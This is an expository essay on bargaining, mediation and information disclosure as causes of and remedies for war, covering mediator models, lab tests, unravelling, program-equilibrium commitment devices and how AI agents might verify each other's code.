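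Fey and Kenkel found that international crises with an ultimatum were no more likely to end in war than those without one. They see this as consistent with their theory, since governments that choose their procedures well should face the same risk whether or not they issue an ultimatum. But the finding supports the theory only weakly, because governments might, for example, save their ultimatums for opponents they expect to give way.

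The result does not cover procedures that rely on chance, such as the earlier scheme in which four out of five claims of strength ended in war, or disputes in which both sides have secrets. A mediator can make use of both chance and secrets on both sides.

### A mediator who keeps secrets

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites figures showing that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those after 1990. Mediators often meet each side separately, a practice known as shuttle diplomacy since Henry Kissinger's trips around the Middle East in the early 1970s. Hörner and his co-authors asked what such a mediator could achieve with no army, no money and no information beyond what the two sides choose to reveal.

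In their model, each of two players privately knows whether it is weak or strong. Each reports to the mediator in private. The mediator then proposes a split or quits. War follows if the mediator quits or either player refuses the proposal.

Suppose two players dispute a prize worth 100, and war destroys 30 of it. Half of all players are strong, and a strong player always beats a weak one, taking the remaining 70 and leaving it nothing. Two players of equal strength are equally likely to win, so each expects 35 from war. A strong player that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 52.5 from war. Two strong players can't both get that much from a prize of 100, so no procedure can guarantee peace. The formulas in *Mediation and Peace* give the following plan, which makes war as rare as possible.

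| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 each |
| One weak, one strong | Proposes 50 each with probability 0.375, and otherwise 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one |
| Both strong | Proposes 50 each with probability 0.5, and otherwise quits |

If both players are honest and accept what the mediator proposes, war happens only when both are strong and the mediator quits. Both are strong in a quarter of disputes, and the mediator quits in half of those, so 87.5% of disputes end peacefully.

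The plan has to satisfy the incentive constraint of the weak player, which could claim to be strong.

| What a weak player reports | Its result against a weak opponent | Its result against a strong opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 50 | 37.5 | 43.75 |
| "Strong" | 62.5 | 25 | 43.75 |

A weak player that pretends to be strong gets more from another weak player, but it risks a hopeless war with a strong one. These two effects cancel exactly, so the weak player has no reason to lie.

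Strong players must also be willing to accept the proposals. A strong player offered 70 knows its opponent is weak and could get no more than 70 by fighting. A strong player offered 50 can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The mediator makes this proposal to half of strong pairs but only 37.5% of unequal pairs, so the opponent is weak with probability 3/7. Fighting is then worth exactly 50, so the strong player has no reason to refuse.

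If the players announced their strength to each other instead, a strong player that heard "weak" would insist on 70. An honest weak player would then average 40, while a liar would take 70 from every weak opponent. To deter the lie, 80% of strong pairs would have to fight, and war would happen in 20% of disputes instead of 12.5%. A weak player loses less by being honest when the mediator keeps its answer confidential, because its opponent often doesn't find out that it admitted weakness. The mediator can therefore deter lying with less war.

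Hörner and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement would do no better than a mediator. In this case an arbitrator would award a strong player 62.5 against a weak one. A mediator can't propose that split, because the strong player would realize that its opponent was weak and fight for 70. But a mediator who sometimes proposes 70 and sometimes 50 gives the strong player the same 62.5 on average.

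Secrecy would also help in the running example if each side lost 9 by fighting. Suppose first that B has to report openly. A could expect 71 from fighting a weak B, so a B that admitted weakness would get at most 29. To deter a weak B from claiming to be strong, at least 55% of claims of strength would have to end in war, even if a claim that A accepted brought B only 51, the least a strong B would accept. War would happen 27.5% of the time.

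A confidential mediator could instead propose 49 for A and 51 for B in 82% of cases where B is strong and 67% of cases where B is weak. In the remaining cases, the mediator would offer B 29 if B is weak and quit if B is strong. A would accept 49 because B would be strong in 55% of the cases where the mediator proposed that split. A weak B would gain nothing by lying, and war would happen only 9% of the time.

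Confidentiality doesn't always help. When few enough rivals are strong and war is not too destructive, direct talks can do as well as the best mediator. Fey and Ramsay showed in earlier work that confidentiality is also useless when the sides are hiding only their costs of war. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* that one side's private costs don't change what its opponent can expect from a war, so the opponent would make the same decision about fighting even if it knew them.

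### The threat to quit

When both players say they are strong, the mediator's plan is to leave half the time, even though the mediator knows that each would get 35 from a war and that both would accept 50.

If the mediator always proposed 50 each to such pairs, a weak player that lied would average 56.25 instead of 43.75. All weak players would then claim to be strong, and the mediator would learn nothing. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediators who can't commit to quitting may be no more effective than direct talks.

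Some evidence suggests that mediators understand this. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed Gianluca Esposito of the Council of Europe, who had taken part in several international mediations, including some connected with the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators value being able to threaten credibly to quit if the parties persist with excessive demands. But quitting over excessive demands is easier than abandoning two parties who would accept an even split. A professional mediator might abandon such parties to protect a reputation that will be useful in later disputes, but a foreign minister who mediates once has no such reason.

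The rivals must also not settle on their own after the mediator quits. The theory still holds if there is a small chance that they resume talks or that the mediator cannot quit, because the mediator can compensate by quitting more often when quitting is possible. It fails if either is likely.

Real mediators often offer more than confidentiality. When Robert Gates mediated between India and Pakistan over Kashmir in 1990, he promised to monitor both sides with American spy satellites and share the results. Neither side could distort this information by lying, so it could be useful even if the mediator would never have abandoned the talks.

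### The mediator in the laboratory

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested the theory at Columbia University in 12 sessions of 12 people each, using the payoffs from the case above. Each player had a 1 in 2 chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a 1 in 3 chance in the other half.

Every group played 20 rounds with direct messages, 20 with a computer mediator and 30 with a participant as mediator. The computer followed the best mediation plan, which stayed on screen. Players could claim to be strong, claim to be weak or stay silent.

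| Share of strong players | How they communicated | Weak players who told the truth | Disputes that ended peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Directly | 31% | 57% |
| Half | Through a computer | 57% | 55% |
| Half | Through a human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| A third | Directly | 30% | 49% |
| A third | Through a computer | 64% | 46% |
| A third | Through a human mediator | 49% | 40% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts. But it did not make peace more common. The computer fell far short of the 87.5% that was possible when half the players were strong, and of the 78% that was possible when a third were. (The second figure is lower because a player who is likely to meet a weak opponent is more tempted to bluff, so the mediator has to quit more often.)

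Casella and her co-authors mainly blame the plan's fragility. A strong player that hears "50" is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so even a few lies can make fighting the better choice. Suppose a tenth of weak players claim to be strong. Some of them will be in pairs where both players report strength, and the mediator proposes 50 each more often to these pairs than to unequal ones. A strong player that hears "50" is then slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, which raises the value of fighting to 50.3.

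That small difference is enough to make a strong player refuse. Once other strong players refuse too, only weak opponents accept an even split, and a strong player would rather fight a weak opponent than split evenly with it. So every strong player should refuse. Peace would then fall from 87.5% to 56%, even if all the players went back to being honest.

Strong players who reported their strength honestly refused a little over a third of the even splits the computer proposed to them. Weak players lied, which made the computer quit more often. Together, the refusals and the lies cancelled the benefit of mediation.

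This fragility can't explain the results of the sessions in which a third of the players were strong, because the computer never proposed an even split to an honest strong player there. About a third of the strong players in those sessions didn't say they were strong, and most of those players then refused the poor offers they received. This didn't lower their average payoff, since a strong player gets 70 from a weak one whether they settle or fight. But it left the weak player with nothing instead of 30. Casella and her co-authors suggest that these strong players may have wanted to decide for themselves when to fight.

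Participants generally lost little by making mistakes. When half the players were strong, 93% of participants playing as strong and 64% of those playing as weak lost less than 5% of what they could have earned by responding perfectly to the others. The same plan also has many equilibria, which differ widely in how much honesty and peace they produce, and nothing guides people to the best one.

Casella and colleagues propose giving players a clear reason to comply, even if this means more war in theory. For example, the mediator could propose 50 each to only 25% of unequal pairs and 36% of strong pairs. A weak player would then gain 1 by being honest, and a strong player would gain 0.7 by accepting 50. The peace rate would fall from 87.5% to 84%, but the plan would still work as long as no more than 18% of weak players lied. In the experiment, 43% of weak players either lied to the computer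 or stayed silent, so a plan for people like these would need a much larger margin. If the mediator never hid a weak player's report, small lies would do little damage, but the peace rate could not exceed the 80% that direct talks allow.

Confidential mediation may still work. Casella and her co-authors mention an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which only one participant had a secret, and mediation made people more honest and brought moderate gains. Governments with expert advisers may also respond more carefully to a mediator's plan than students do in a 90-minute session. But the experiment by Casella and her co-authors shows that honest reports are not enough for peace, because rivals must also trust each other's honesty enough to accept a split that they could profitably refuse if the other side were weak.

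### Peace talks that encourage arming

The discussion so far has treated the rivals' strength as fixed. If they can choose how strong to be, a procedure that makes war less likely may encourage them to arm, because war is the main penalty for arming. Meirowitz and colleagues studied this in a model where each side first decides in secret whether to bear the cost of becoming strong.

The payoffs are the same as before, and arming costs 12.5. Without talks, each side demands 70 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak. Only two strong sides make incompatible demands and fight. When half of all sides are armed, a strong side expects 52.5 and a weak one 40. The difference equals the cost of arming, so arming and not arming are equally good, and the proportion of armed sides stays at half. War happens in 25% of disputes.

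If direct talks allow one strong pair in ten to settle, arming becomes more attractive, so more sides arm. The share of armed sides rises until an armed side again has a 50% chance of ending up in a war, because at that risk a side does equally well whether or not it arms. Since a tenth of strong pairs now settle, the share must reach 56% to produce that risk. An armed side is as likely to fight as before, but more sides are armed, so war becomes more common overall.

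| Procedure | Sides that arm | Strong pairs that settle | Overall chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | None | 25% |
| Direct talks | 56% | 10% | 28% |
| Confidential mediator | 44% | 18% | 16% |

The best mediator avoids this effect by giving strong players no more on average than they could expect from fighting. The benefits of avoiding war go to weak players instead. The mediator does this only to keep reports honest, but reducing the reward for pretending to be strong also reduces the reward for becoming strong.

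Meirowitz and his co-authors prove the finding about direct talks only for a middle range of arming costs, which in this example runs from 11.4 to 14. They also assume that neither side can see whether the other is arming. If the two sides could see this, arming might deter an attack, and the calculation would change.

The favorable result for mediators depends on a fragile part of the plan. To keep arming at 44%, the mediator must sometimes propose an even split between a strong player and a weak one, and the strong player must accept it. Casella and colleagues note that this broke down in their experiment, and they advise caution.

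### Software as the mediator

The ideal mediator needs very little intelligence, because it only has to receive two reports, draw a random number and look up a proposal in a short table. The computer at Columbia did only this. Software might also be more reliable than people at quitting when the plan requires it. When half the players were strong, the human mediators in the experiment quit on 36% of the pairs in which both players claimed strength, while the computer's plan was to quit on 50%. The humans quit less often even though they earned more for quitting than for making a proposal that a player refused.

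Recent research on AI mediators has mostly concerned other skills. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared language models with novice human mediators. The models were significantly better at reducing negative emotion and suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that they helped people find deals that benefited both sides.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each party before a human mediator brings them together. The researchers tested it on a quarrel between roommates. Such private conversations could collect the reports that the theory requires, but a quarrel between roommates doesn't test whether either party would admit that it was likely to lose a fight. A system trained to bring people to agreement might also fail to withdraw when both parties claimed to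 be strong.

Both sides would have to trust that the software kept their reports secret, including from whoever ran it. If a strong player could secretly read its opponent's report, it would refuse every even split with a player that had admitted weakness, and an honest weak player's average would fall from 43.75 to 34.4. A weak player that claimed strength would still average 43.75, so one that suspected a leak would lie. Cryptography may let two sides run such a program jointly without trusting a third party.

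They would also have to trust the random draws. A government that could influence the draws could make sure that its own side got 70 more often, or that the program never quit when that government was unprepared for war. Publishing the program wouldn't prevent this unless both sides could check that the numbers were random and that nobody had known them in advance.

Another difficulty is that the plan depends on the table's figures for how common strong rivals are and how a war between each pair of types would turn out. If the software assumed that half of all rivals were strong, but both sides believed the true figure was 45%, a strong player that was told "50" would value a fight at 51.7 and refuse. In a laboratory the experimenter sets these numbers, but two governments would have to agree on them before their first exchange, and they could disagree about them just as they disagree about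 who would win.

The software's commitment to quit is the hardest to make credible, because people can restart the program or run another copy. If the rules allowed one more attempt whenever the software quit, three-quarters of the pairs that claimed to be strong would settle, and a weak player that lied would average 50 instead of 43.75. Both sides would therefore have to promise not to try again, even if a random number led to a war that each would rather avoid. This seems almost impossible for two governments to promise. It is easier for the parties to a lawsuit, because the trial goes ahead on its scheduled date unless they agree to stop it, but they would still have to resist settling on their own before then.

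## Verifiable evidence and conditional disclosure

Public claims, costly signals and reports to a mediator inform A only if something makes lying unattractive to a weak B. Evidence can make lying impossible. A strong B can let A's inspectors count its tanks, and a weak B can't imitate this because it doesn't have the tanks, however much it would gain from seeming strong. *Verifiable disclosure* means showing evidence that its owner can withhold but can't fake.

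In the running example, a strong B gets 60 if it proves its strength and 50 if it fights, so it shows its proof. A weak B can only stay silent. A knows that a strong B would have shown proof, so it takes silence to mean weakness and offers 20, which a weak B accepts. War happened half the time when B could only talk, and now it no longer happens. A's average result rises from 55 to 60, and B's from 35 to 40.

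A strong B gains only 10 by convincing A. That gain was too small to support a costly signal, because a weak B would have gained 40 by copying it. The same gain is enough here because a weak B can't copy the proof at all.

### How silence comes to mean weakness

The same reasoning works with many levels of strength. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981, and it is now called *unravelling*.

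Suppose B has one of five equally likely levels of strength, which give it a 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% chance of winning. If B proves its level, it gets a share equal to that chance. If B stays silent, A offers it a share equal to the average chance across the levels at which A expects B to stay silent.

| Silent Bs' chances of winning | A's offer to a silent B | Which of them would do better by disclosing |
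|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 40 | 50% and 60% |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 30 | 40% |
| 20%, 30% | 25 | 30% |
| 20% | 20 | None |

The strongest Bs lose most by being taken for average, so they disclose first. This lowers the average strength of those still silent, which gives the next-strongest a reason to disclose. The rivals needn't go through these steps in practice. The arrangements in the first three rows can't last, because in each one some silent B would rather disclose. In the last row only the weakest B is silent, so A can infer its exact strength from its silence.

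In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) distinguish when full disclosure is possible from when it is inevitable. It is possible if the listener assumes the worst about anyone who hides something. It is inevitable only if every group of silent types contains one that would strictly gain by revealing itself. The listener must also interpret silence correctly. If A kept offering 40 to every silent B, the weaker ones would stay silent.

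### Costly proof and missing proof

Inspections can be expensive and disruptive. In the two-type example, a strong B would pay up to 10 to prove its strength, so unravelling would still occur if an inspection cost 5. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the general point that costs prevent unravelling only if they offset the benefit of disclosing.

With five levels of strength, a moderate cost of proof stops disclosure before it reaches the weakest types. If proof costs 6, the three strongest types still disclose. A B with a 30% chance of winning would be left with 24 after proving its strength, so it prefers to stay silent with the weakest type and take 25. There is still no war, but A can't tell the two silent types apart. If proof cost more than 10, no B would provide it, because every type would do better by fighting.

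Evidence also loses value as it ages. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who can pay to certify how recent their information is. The difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as information gets older, so if certification costs anything, people with old information don't certify it. An army might likewise pay to show that its last inspection was a week ago, but it probably wouldn't pay to show that it was 50 weeks ago instead of 51.

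Unravelling can also fail if A isn't sure that B has evidence to show, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose only 80% of strong Bs can prove their strength. A silent B then has a one in six chance of being strong, far below the 80% chance at which A would concede 60. A therefore offers 20, and the strong Bs without proof fight. War occurs in 10% of cases, always with a B that would have disclosed its strength if it could.

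### When full disclosure earns nothing

A strong B has a reason to disclose its strength because A and B then settle at the agreed odds, which gives B 10 more than fighting would. If A could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Fearon's model, it would offer a proven strong B only 50 and a proven weak B only 10. Each could get that much by fighting, so neither type would gain by proving its strength.

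Ali and his co-authors study this situation in general. In a typical case, a shopper could prove to a monopolist how much a product is worth to them. The monopolist would then charge exactly that amount, so the shopper never gains from the monopolist knowing the exact value. Ali and his co-authors show that disclosure can then have almost any outcome, from complete openness to complete silence, and can approximate anything the shopper could have achieved by committing to a disclosure policy in advance.

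Vague evidence is especially useful in such cases. Suppose half of weak Bs keep their army in the north and half in the south, and a document can prove that B is not one of the weak northern ones. Strong Bs and weak southern Bs present it, and two-thirds of those who do are strong. A does equally well by offering this group 50 or 10, so it may as well offer 50, which they all accept. It offers 10 to the weak northern Bs, who also accept. War disappears, and B receives the whole benefit. B's average rises from 30 to 40, while A still averages 60, the same as under Fearon's rules without disclosure.

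This works only because the evidence divides weak Bs into groups of the right size. If every weak B could present the same document, they all would, and A would go back to offering 10. The theorem therefore assumes very many possible types, each unlikely.

Several other papers study senders who prefer not to reveal everything about themselves. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives conditions under which a sender who cannot commit to a policy in advance can do as well as one who does. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender who is initially uninformed and privately chooses what evidence to look for, as a government might choose which military exercises to hold before it knows how its army will perform.

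It is hard to predict which of the many possible outcomes rivals will reach. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) proposes narrowing them down by rejecting any equilibrium in which some group of types could all gain by jointly announcing a different plan, even though the listener correctly works out who has joined. One result covers *revelation aversion*, the paper's term for cases where the sender's worst outcome is having its type revealed. But the paper assumes that all types want the same things, whereas a strong B will refuse offers that a weak B would accept.

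### When the ability to disclose does harm

Unravelling can leave a side worse off than if it could prove nothing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be weak or strong, and an AI adviser knows which. The adviser wants to help the defender and can publicly prove what it knows. An attacker then chooses how hard to attack. Each cell below lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

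| Attacker's choice | Against a strong defender | Against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |

Without the adviser, the attacker does best on average with a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. With the adviser, a strong defender can have its strength proved, so the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now knows that silence means weakness, so it launches a major attack on every silent defender. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5.

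Private advice can also harm the side that receives it. In a second example, the defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, and it loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Without advice it declines to guess, and the attacker's best response gives the defender 3. An adviser that knew the answer would always want to share it, because a correct guess helps the defender whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and changes its choice, so the defender gets only 2.

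In both examples, the adviser could restore the better outcome if it could bind itself to stay silent. Otherwise, it would speak whenever it learned something useful. A government that builds an excellent system for verifying its own strength may therefore regret it if its army turns out to be weak.

### Evidence that exposes a weak point

Sometimes the evidence is useful to the enemy. In 1904, Japan could not have explained how it planned to win without showing Russia what to guard against. Suppose proving its strength lowers B's chance of winning by d. A strong B's chance then falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − d, and so does its share of the settlement.

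| d | Strong B's share after proving its strength | Strong B's value from fighting without proof | A's value from fighting after it sees the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

A strong B discloses only if d is below 0.10. Above that, it hides its evidence and fights.

The fight is still just as wasteful. When d is 0.15, A gets 30 from fighting and B gets 50. Both would be 10 better off if A looked at the evidence, ignored the weakness it revealed and conceded 60. But once A had seen the evidence, it could get 45 by fighting, more than the 40 it would keep by honouring the deal. A is tempted to break its promise when d is above 0.10, which is also when B needs the promise.

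*Conditional Recall* (2025) traces this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noted in 1972 that buyers want to check information before they pay for it, but no longer need to pay once they have seen it. According to the paper, the problem is likely to be especially acute among AI agents, which can process and exploit information at scale.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) presents a model of war built around such a weakness. B is weak or strong, as in the running example, but it also has a weak point in one of two places. A can attack either place, whether or not the two sides go to war. A would gain from attacking the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack if it thinks the two are equally likely. Inspectors sent to measure B's army would also discover where the weak point is.

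In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton work out when war follows. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and offers only what a weak B would accept if the share of strong rivals is below (p_S − p_W)/(p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B), where p_S and p_W are a strong and a weak B's chances of winning. With the running example's figures, that limit is two-thirds. If a strong B let A inspect it, A would offer only what B could get by fighting, and would then attack B's weak point. A strong B therefore refuses inspection even if the weak point is small.

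B could solve the problem by proving only its strength. Unravelling would work as usual, and A would never need to learn where the weak point was. But this may not be possible, because an AI system might have to share its source code or all the parameters of its neural network, and these may not separate neatly into a part about strength and a part about weaknesses.

Even complete freedom over what to reveal doesn't always prevent war. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and those camped higher up are tougher. An attacker who doesn't know where the warriors are will drop its paratroopers in the wrong place, which may keep the paratroopers away from the village. A village whose warriors are camped low therefore prefers to say nothing. With the costs of war that DiGiovanni and Clifton chose, about 62% of villages stay silent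 and fight, and in some of these cases both sides would have done better by settling.

### Programs that read each other's code

B needs a way to show its evidence only to an A that can't misuse it. Research on *program equilibrium* suggests how computer agents might arrange this. This research began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

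In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz imagined a game in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, the two programs cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face defection, so neither wants to change. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Such an equilibrium needn't be good for the players. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if the players submit programs that ignore each other, so two programs that always defect are an equilibrium too.

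Requiring identical code is fragile because an extra space would end cooperation. One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Another, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, runs the other program to determine what it would do. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without running the other. Eventually one of the simulated programs does this. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does each earlier program in the chain.

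All of this work assumed that the players knew everything about the game except each other's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton were the first to apply it to players with private information.

### Disclosing only to a matching device

In their model, each player learns its own type and then submits a *commitment device*. The device determines what the player will do and to whom it will disclose its type, both depending on the other players' devices. Disclosure is truthful because a device can't present a type its player doesn't have.

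In the running example, A and B might both submit a device that checks whether the other side's device matches. If it matches, the device discloses everything and then settles, with B getting 60 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. If it doesn't match, the device discloses nothing and fights. A's device also rules out any use of what A learns about B's weak point. B's device can read this rule before it discloses anything, so B no longer has to rely on a promise that A will be tempted to break.

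DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can achieve any outcome that is *feasible* and *individually rational*. An outcome is feasible when some plan of action, possibly involving random choices, would produce it if everyone's type were known. It is individually rational when each type of each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff without revealing their own private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this result a *folk theorem*, after similar results about repeated games.

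If all players submit the matching device, they all disclose their information and carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the others still disclose to each other, so they have the information they need to punish that player as effectively as possible. The deviating player learns nothing from them and gets no more than it could secure alone. By the second condition, the plan gives it at least that much, so it gains nothing by deviating. The converse also holds, because a player would refuse to take part in a plan if it expected less from it than it could secure alone.

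The incentive constraint doesn't apply to DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices. It did apply in a similar theorem that the economist Françoise Forges proved in 2013 for devices that couldn't disclose anything. A weak B fails the constraint by 40, because it would get 60 by claiming to be strong and only 20 by admitting that it is weak. With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, that claim wouldn't get a weak B the strong B's share, because A's device responds to the type that B's device discloses. A weak B can only choose between taking part, which brings it 20, and being punished, which leaves it with 10. A strong B chooses between 60 and 50, so both types take part.

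The threat of punishment works fully only if disclosure is conditional. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had earlier studied devices that disclosed to everyone and punished those who didn't disclose in return. Those devices can achieve fewer outcomes, because a cheat would already have the punisher's secrets by the time of the punishment and could exploit them.

### A program that simulates its counterpart

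Devices that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves have the same fragility as Tennenholtz's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that responds to its counterpart's behavior. The program builds on Oesterheld's idea, but it must choose whether to disclose as well as whether to settle.

Suppose A and B both use it. To decide whether to settle, A's program first runs B's program to see whether it would disclose. If it wouldn't, A's program punishes. If it would, A's program runs it again to see whether it would settle, and settles only if the answer is yes. To decide whether to disclose, A's program makes the same two checks. If B had secretly written a program that collected A's secrets and then attacked, A's program would see the attack in the simulation and disclose nothing. (With more than two players, the program also discloses to others who are joining in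 a punishment, so that they can coordinate it.)

B's program makes its decisions by simulating A's, which simulates B's, and so on. To end this, the programs share a random draw at each level of simulation. With a small probability ε, the draw makes the programs at that level cooperate without further checks. When this happens at two levels in a row, the simulations stop. For each program one level up, the simulated counterpart discloses and settles, so the program does the same. This repeats at each level up to the real decision, so two copies of the program always settle.

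The programs have to share their random draws because each simulation can start several more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calculates that if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the total grows faster than separate draws can end it. A shared draw stops every branch at the same level. The programs also can't detect how deep in the simulation they are, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and still cheat in reality.

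A program can't just cooperate in a dispute over shares, because the right split depends on B's strength, which is private information. So when the next level of simulation is about to cooperate without checking, the program still runs a shortened check that B's program discloses, and stops B's program if it tries to run any other program. This guarantees that the simulations end, but it occasionally punishes a counterpart that would have cooperated.

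Cooperating without checking also makes the program slightly exploitable. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a cheater can gain at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by (1/(1 − ε)² − 1). If the largest payoff is 100, the limit is about 2 when ε is 1% and about 0.2 when ε is 0.1%. But the smaller ε makes the simulations run much deeper, because two successes in a row take about a million levels on average, compared with about 10,000 when ε is 1%. Agents would need some way to reuse results from one simulation to the next, or they would have to use a larger ε and tolerate larger gains from cheating.

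### What the devices require

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their theorem as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires. Each side must be able to show that the code it shares is the code that will run. It must also share this code without revealing the secrets stored in it, perhaps by letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment. They left open how to build their program with machine learning, although they thought that neural networks could replace some of its fixed rules.

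Developers may have to cooperate before their agents can, because a neural network's commitments may be implicit in millions of parameters, and an agent trained by one company may be unable to interpret another's. The simulating program eases this requirement because its counterpart doesn't need to have the same code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also eases it, by having language models read an opponent's code and infer what it will do without a formal proof. But a mistaken inference does much more harm when an agent is about to reveal a weak point than when it is choosing a move in a simple game.

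Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. In their alternative, each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals. Otherwise each acts as it likes. Agents trained this way cooperated more successfully than those trained by several other methods. But all the agents in this model can see the state of the world, so none can hide its strength. The method could bind A and B to a split of the prize, but A could not learn from it whether B deserved 60 or 20.

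The theorem also does not determine which outcome the players will choose. In the running example, devices could give a strong B anything from 50 to 90, as long as a weak B gets at least 10 and A averages at least 50. Suppose A submits a device that settles with a strong B only at 50, while B's device requires 60. Each device can read the other perfectly, and both carry out their threats, so the players fight, although either split would have been better for A and no worse for B.

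### Why capable agents might still fight

In the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would avoid costly wars without special help. Agents with conditional disclosure and commitment always have an efficient outcome available, so they conclude that agents who don't disclose in this way must be unable to. In one part of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, they give three reasons why agents might be unable to disclose conditionally.

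An agent may be able to build a more transparent successor but fall dangerously behind its rivals while doing so. AI systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves, in which case they would be little better than people at solving these problems. Finally, some facts may be too complex to disclose. For example, a civilization can't give a short proof of how willing it is to fight if the only way to find out is to run simulations of it that require a lot of computation.

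These reasons seem strongest early in the development of advanced AI, when agents are under the most pressure and have the least experience with each other. The third reason could apply at any time, but it matters less in ordinary disputes, where a rough measure of strength is often enough. In the running example, A only needs to be 80% sure that B is strong.

Even with better disclosure and commitment, agents may make incompatible demands, because an agent may have to bind itself before it knows what its rival will do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that whatever makes promises credible may also make threats credible, and that agents might race to commit first. People might also hand decisions to AI agents because a threat is more believable when no human can call it off. Clifton and his co-authors suggest that agents could agree in advance on a second bargaining procedure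 in case their first commitments clash, and a third in case the second fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a related failsafe for agents that can read each other's programs.

Clifton and his co-authors say that small improvements in commitment or disclosure could increase losses from conflict, and report that some of their organisation's modelling supports this. The running example shows how this could happen with disclosure. Suppose 90% of rivals are strong and none can prove it. A concedes 60 to everyone who claims to be strong, and there is no war. Then a new inspection method lets 80% of strong rivals prove their strength, and they use it. Only 64% of the remaining rivals are strong, which is too few for A to keep conceding 60. A offers them 20, and the strong ones fight, so war occurs in 18% of cases. There would again be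 no war if every strong rival could use the method.

Some agents might not want to avoid a fight, because they value harming their rival for its own sake or prefer endless punishment to a settlement they consider unfair. Clifton and his co-authors think extreme forms of these preferences are unlikely, but milder forms would still make peace harder. If a strong B cared as much about reducing A's payoff as about increasing its own, it would refuse anything below 60 instead of 50, and the bargaining range would shrink from 20 to 10. Training could produce such preferences by accident if it rewarded agents for beating their opponents rather than for doing well.

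## Checking an AI agent's code and reasoning

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem assumes that no device can present a type its owner doesn't have, but nothing guarantees this for real AI agents. Suppose B's agent announces that B would win with probability 0.6, and offers A its code to read. Before A concedes 60, it needs to know that the agent had true information about B's forces and plans, that the model B describes really ran on that information, that the reasoning A is shown led to the forecast, and that the same agent will act for B after the talks. Recent technical progress has been fastest on showing which model ran.

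### Proving which model ran

B first publishes a *commitment* to its model, a short fingerprint that B can't later match to a different model. With each answer, B supplies a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs mainly as a way for users to confirm which model answered them, but also as a possible tool for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

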